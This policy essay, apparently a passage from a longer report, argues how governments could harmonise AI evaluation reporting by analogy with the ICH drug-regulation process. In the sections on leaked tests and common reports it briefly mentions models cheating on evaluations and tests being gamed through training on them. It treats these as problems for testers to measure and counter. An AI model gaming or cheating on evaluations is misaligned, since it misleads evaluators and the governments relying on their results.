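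For its first two decades, ICH gave industry and regulators equal numbers of seats on its steering committee and in its expert groups. Countries outside the three regions had no vote, although many of them later adopted the guidelines. MSF Access Campaign's *The globalisation of regulatory requirements* calls this a kind of "creeping privatization" of international regulation. *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Dagron, 2019) describes how guidelines with no legal force became global standards.

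Berman examined who gained and lost from ICH's rules on manufacturing and clinical trials. Both sets of rules raised compliance costs, which large exporters could afford more easily than small local producers or publicly funded researchers. In some cases, Berman argues, the rules served multinational companies at the expense of patients who needed treatments. But they also generally improved the scientific and regulatory skills of the countries that adopted them.

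ICH's defenders reply that regulators need the industry's expertise, because companies have more staff and know the newest methods. Henney rejected the charge that ICH was an "exclusive club", pointing out that it published its drafts and any country could comment. But the members could ignore those comments, so this is a weak answer for a country that has to accept the result.

ICH's later reforms are a better answer. In 2012 it gave regulators the final say over guidelines, and in 2015 it became an association under Swiss law and opened its membership to regulators from the rest of the world. It had 8 members and 2 observers that year. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic, the newest being Pakistan and New Zealand. But influence has spread more slowly than membership, and in May 2021 founding and standing members still supplied 441 of the 759 experts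 in ICH's working groups.

ICH lets new members adopt its guidelines in stages. A regulator that wants to join should already apply three guidelines, which cover stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials. It then has five years to adopt five more, including the CTD. Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, reports that adoption among newer members and observers has risen since 2019. ICH commissioned the survey, but the result is plausible because membership depends on adopting the guidelines.

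### Reasons to expect faster progress on AI

The Network has moved much faster than ICH did. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, published their points of agreement in February 2026 and finished their first guidance in July. But ICH had a harder task, because it had to settle what companies must do in three legal systems. The Network mostly asks evaluators to explain their choices. Its guidance is voluntary, and much of the detail was already in NIST's draft.

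AI evaluators also have shared software, which drug companies in 1990 did not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points evaluators to two packages, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore, that include many public benchmarks. If two institutes run the same version of a benchmark in Inspect, they use the same questions and scoring code without having to negotiate them. They can still choose different prompts, token limits and numbers of attempts, so their results may still differ.

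There are also few organisations to bring together. CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with five leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that all the private organisations evaluating the most advanced models were in the United States or Britain. A group this small could agree on a report format in a few meetings. But Berman's criticism of ICH would also apply to it, because the countries most likely to rely on the reports would have had no part in designing the format.

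### Fast-changing models and leaked tests

A standard that names particular tests or limits may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. A better standard would give a rule for choosing the limit. For example, testers could keep doubling the token limit until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score. If a model scores 31% with 10 million tokens, 40% with 20 million, 45% with 40 million and 46% with 80 million, they would stop and publish all four results. Testers who ran out of money before reaching that point would report that the score was still rising. The next model may need ten times as many tokens, but testers could still use the same rule.

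Specialists update ICH's standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, twice a year without regulators having to renegotiate its structure. Governments could similarly agree on a lasting format for AI evaluation reports and let a small technical group replace the list of recommended tests every few months.

Publishing a common test also makes it easier for developers to train on it. Testers can keep some questions private. They can also insert a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps detect whether a published test has ended up in training data, as ISED notes.

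Schools deal with leaked exams by setting a new exam on the same syllabus every year, and AI testers could do the same. They would have to check whether the tests were equally hard. Suppose an older open-weight model, trained before either test existed, scores 60% on last year's test and 54% on this year's. The new test is probably harder, so a model that scores 70% on it might have scored about 76% on the old one. This correction is rough, because the new questions may be harder for some models than for others, but it would let readers compare results from different years without testers reusing questions.

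### Tests that nobody can publish

Testers can't safely publish some biology and cybersecurity tests, so most governments will never see the questions. One solution is to keep the questions in one place and test the models there. NIST's programme for testing models on blind data does this in a closed environment, as Bordoloi (2026) describes in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*.

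The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it doesn't yet help a government worried about weapons. PYMNTS reports that any organisation or individual that accepts the conditions can take part, though NIST is limiting the number of participants at first. If NIST or another institute later ran dangerous-capability tests in this way, a foreign ministry could ask for results on a model it planned to use without receiving the questions.

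Governments could also agree on what an institute must disclose about a secret test. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A common rule might require institutes to publish at least the number of questions, who wrote them, how specialists scored on the test and which outside body checked the questions.

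In 2026 the US government withheld its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release, as well as test questions. The White House drew up the framework after an executive order in June. It finalised the text in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents.

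Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and released none of them. One was the seven-page framework itself, which the government withheld partly under the exemption for classified information.

A foreign government that received a test result under this framework could not find out from public documents what the review had covered. It could judge the result only by the reviewer's record, which is still very short. The damage may be limited, because the framework could mostly concern which models companies should submit and when. NIST still publishes draft guidance on test methods, and CAISI published the main test conditions with its results for Kimi K3. A government can keep its arrangements with companies secret and still describe its tests in a common format, but no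 standard will help outside readers if the tests are classified too.

### What developers would gain

The most serious obstacle may be that developers have little incentive to support common standards. Drug companies supported ICH because they had to submit a dossier in each region anyway. Most countries don't require approval for AI models, so developers can skip foreign reports and avoid their cost without a common standard.

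That is starting to change for the largest developers, who would save work if one risk report could satisfy the EU, California and New York. The *Five-step roadmap* similarly argues that companies could operate across borders more cheaply if countries based their rules on similar evaluations, even if some made the tests compulsory and others left them voluntary. But the current rules in the EU, California and New York don't make a company wait for approval, so developers are under less pressure than drug companies were.

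Countries without such laws could use their purchasing power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a report in a common format costs a developer $400,000 and that selling a model to one small country's hospitals earns it $100,000. If only that country demands the report, the developer will probably decline to sell. If 20 such countries demand the same report, the developer earns $2 million from them and the report is worth writing. If each of the 20 designs its own format, each report again costs more than the developer earns from the country that demands it.

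This would work best for hospitals, banks and ministries, which can insist on a report before they sign a contract. It would give governments no control over models that their citizens download or use through a website.

### Countries outside the Network

China has leading developers and its own testing institutes, but it doesn't belong to the Network and seems unlikely to join soon. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

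Some in China are interested in common evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report led from China with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. The report doesn't represent any government's position, and agreeing that evidence should be comparable is much easier than agreeing on how to test a model's cyberattack capabilities.

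The Network could begin without China, as ICH did. China's medicines regulator joined ICH only in 2017, after the founders had written most of the guidelines. The British and American institutes have tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, without China's membership, but they couldn't do this with a model that a Chinese company kept on its own servers. Chinese institutes may also develop a rival format in the meantime, and countries that use both American and Chinese models would then have to learn to read two formats.

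Most of the states likely to rely on foreign evaluations are outside the Network too. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were better prepared institutionally than for evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A country with so little preparation for evaluation may not have anyone to send to a technical meeting. The British institute, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

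The Network could give relying states a role like that of ICH's observers, who can propose topics and nominate experts but can't vote on guidelines. It could also ask these states' officials to read draft reports and describe what they had misunderstood. This would require much less expertise than designing a test, and might reveal problems that specialists overlook. For example, an official might be unable to tell from a report whether the testers used any language other than English.

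### Bodies that could write the standards

Besides the Network and NIST, several other bodies write standards or reporting rules for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The OECD runs a framework, based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, in which developers answer common questions about how they manage risks.

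| Body | Main output so far | Speed | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Guidance on automated evaluations | Seven months from meeting to guidance | Nine countries and the EU |
| ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI, and other general standards | Often about three years per standard | National standards bodies from most of the world, including China |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses | Missed the original deadline of April 2025 | National bodies from 34 European countries |
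| NIST | Drafts on benchmarks, custom evaluations and uplift studies | Drafts within months, but no final benchmark guidance by early December 2026 | One US agency, though anyone can comment |
| OECD | Reporting framework for developers | About 16 months from the G7 code to the framework | 38 member countries, mostly rich |

The Network is the best place to settle technical details, because its members run the tests and meet regularly. However, its guidance has no legal force, and most countries had no say in it. A standard from ISO and IEC would have a much better claim to be international, but they usually work so slowly that a detailed test method would be obsolete by the time they published it.

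CEN and CENELEC have the most legal influence, because under the AI Act a company is presumed to comply with the law if it follows one of their standards that the EU has officially listed. But they are working mainly on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the rules for the most capable general-purpose models are in the code of practice. The OECD has turned common methods into an obligation to accept foreign data for chemicals, but its AI framework covers companies' practices in general and would need much more detail on individual tests.

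These bodies could divide the work. In 2006, ICH decided to develop electronic specifications with standards organisations rather than alone, and it finished the first guideline under this arrangement in 2012. For AI, the Network could write a short report format, use it for a year, and then pass it to ISO and IEC. NIST's "Zero Draft" project similarly prepares a fairly complete text before the formal process begins, so that the committee has a draft to work from.

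### Common tests, procedures or reports

Governments also have to decide whether to standardise tests, procedures or reporting. Suppose three institutes want to know how often a model refuses to help Swahili speakers with hacking. With a common test, they would all use the same 200 requests. With a common procedure, they would each write their own requests but follow the same rules on translation, attempts and scoring. With common reporting, they could test the model however they liked but would report the same kinds of details about their methods.

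If the institutes find refusal rates of 92%, 85% and 70%, the gaps are easiest to interpret with a common test, because differences in the requests can't explain them. But a developer can train its model to refuse those 200 requests, and ISED warns that overly rigid standards may encourage this kind of gaming. With a common procedure, the developer has no fixed list to train on, but the institute that found 70% may have written more persuasive requests. With only a common report, a reader might learn that this institute had switched off the developer's filter, but couldn't calculate what the rate would have been with the filter on.

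NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a common procedure, a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own goals. A hospital and a bank could both follow it and end up with completely different tests. This suits buyers who want to know whether a system works in their own setting, but other people would learn little from the results without a full report.

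A common report format is the best place to start, because it doesn't require institutes to agree on which dangers matter most or how to measure them, and it can remain in use through many generations of models. It would also show which differences in method cause the most trouble, so institutes could agree on procedures for those. Procedures for counting cheating and refusals would be early candidates. Institutes could also run a few common tests, with new questions each year, to check whether they get similar results.

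ICH worked in the opposite order and harmonised dozens of test requirements before it finished the CTD. That made sense for companies, because repeating an animal study or a clinical trial costs far more than rearranging a dossier. But a government without testers doesn't pay for the tests and mainly needs to understand them.

### The smallest useful set of agreements

A state with no testers of its own could interpret a foreign evaluation with the help of five agreements, none of which requires a common test, a common threshold for danger or an accredited evaluator.

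| Agreement | What the reader could do with it | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact identifier for each tested model, with its safeguards and settings | Check whether the local version is the tested one | Evaluators often name the version, but there is no common identifier |
| A short public summary with fixed sections | Find the purpose, method, raw results, uncertainty and limits | Several voluntary formats, but no agreement between governments on one |
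| Basic rules of conduct | Judge whether to believe the tester | AEF-1 for private evaluators, who check themselves, and nothing equivalent for institutes |
| A way to request restricted details | Ask about a gap that matters locally | Proposals for tiers of access, but no general route for states outside the Network |
| Notice of corrections and new versions | Learn when a result no longer applies | No common system |

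A hash can identify an open-weight model. For a model on a company's servers, the developer would have to issue a version number and promise to update it with every change to the model or its filters. A foreign government would struggle to check that promise, though it could occasionally repeat a few public test questions and look for a sudden change in the answers.

The summary should give raw counts as well as a score, including how often the model cheated or refused. Readers can then apply their own scoring rule, so the institutes don't have to agree on one first. The summary should also name the decision that the test was meant to inform. According to UK AISI, the French institute recommends identifying that decision before testing, along with what results would change the next step. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the Network's members already favour report templates, so this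 agreement is the closest of the five to completion.

The rules of conduct could cover only plans, logs and conflicts of interest. Government institutes should follow them too. The British institute and CAISI could begin by checking each other's records and publishing the findings.

The other two agreements need some ongoing work. Each institute would have to name a contact for foreign governments and decide which governments could receive confidential material. It would also need to keep a public list of its evaluations and add a notice when it found a mistake or the developer replaced the model. Suppose Zambia's health ministry had approved a chatbot for clinics based on a British test, and the developer then changed the chatbot's filters. Without a notice, the ministry might rely for years on a test of a version no longer in use.

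The British and American institutes could adopt most of this for their next joint evaluation without a treaty or a new law. They would need developers' consent to share restricted details more widely, and developers have little reason to agree to share them with a country that neither buys much from them nor regulates them. To get those details, relying states would probably have to negotiate as a group.
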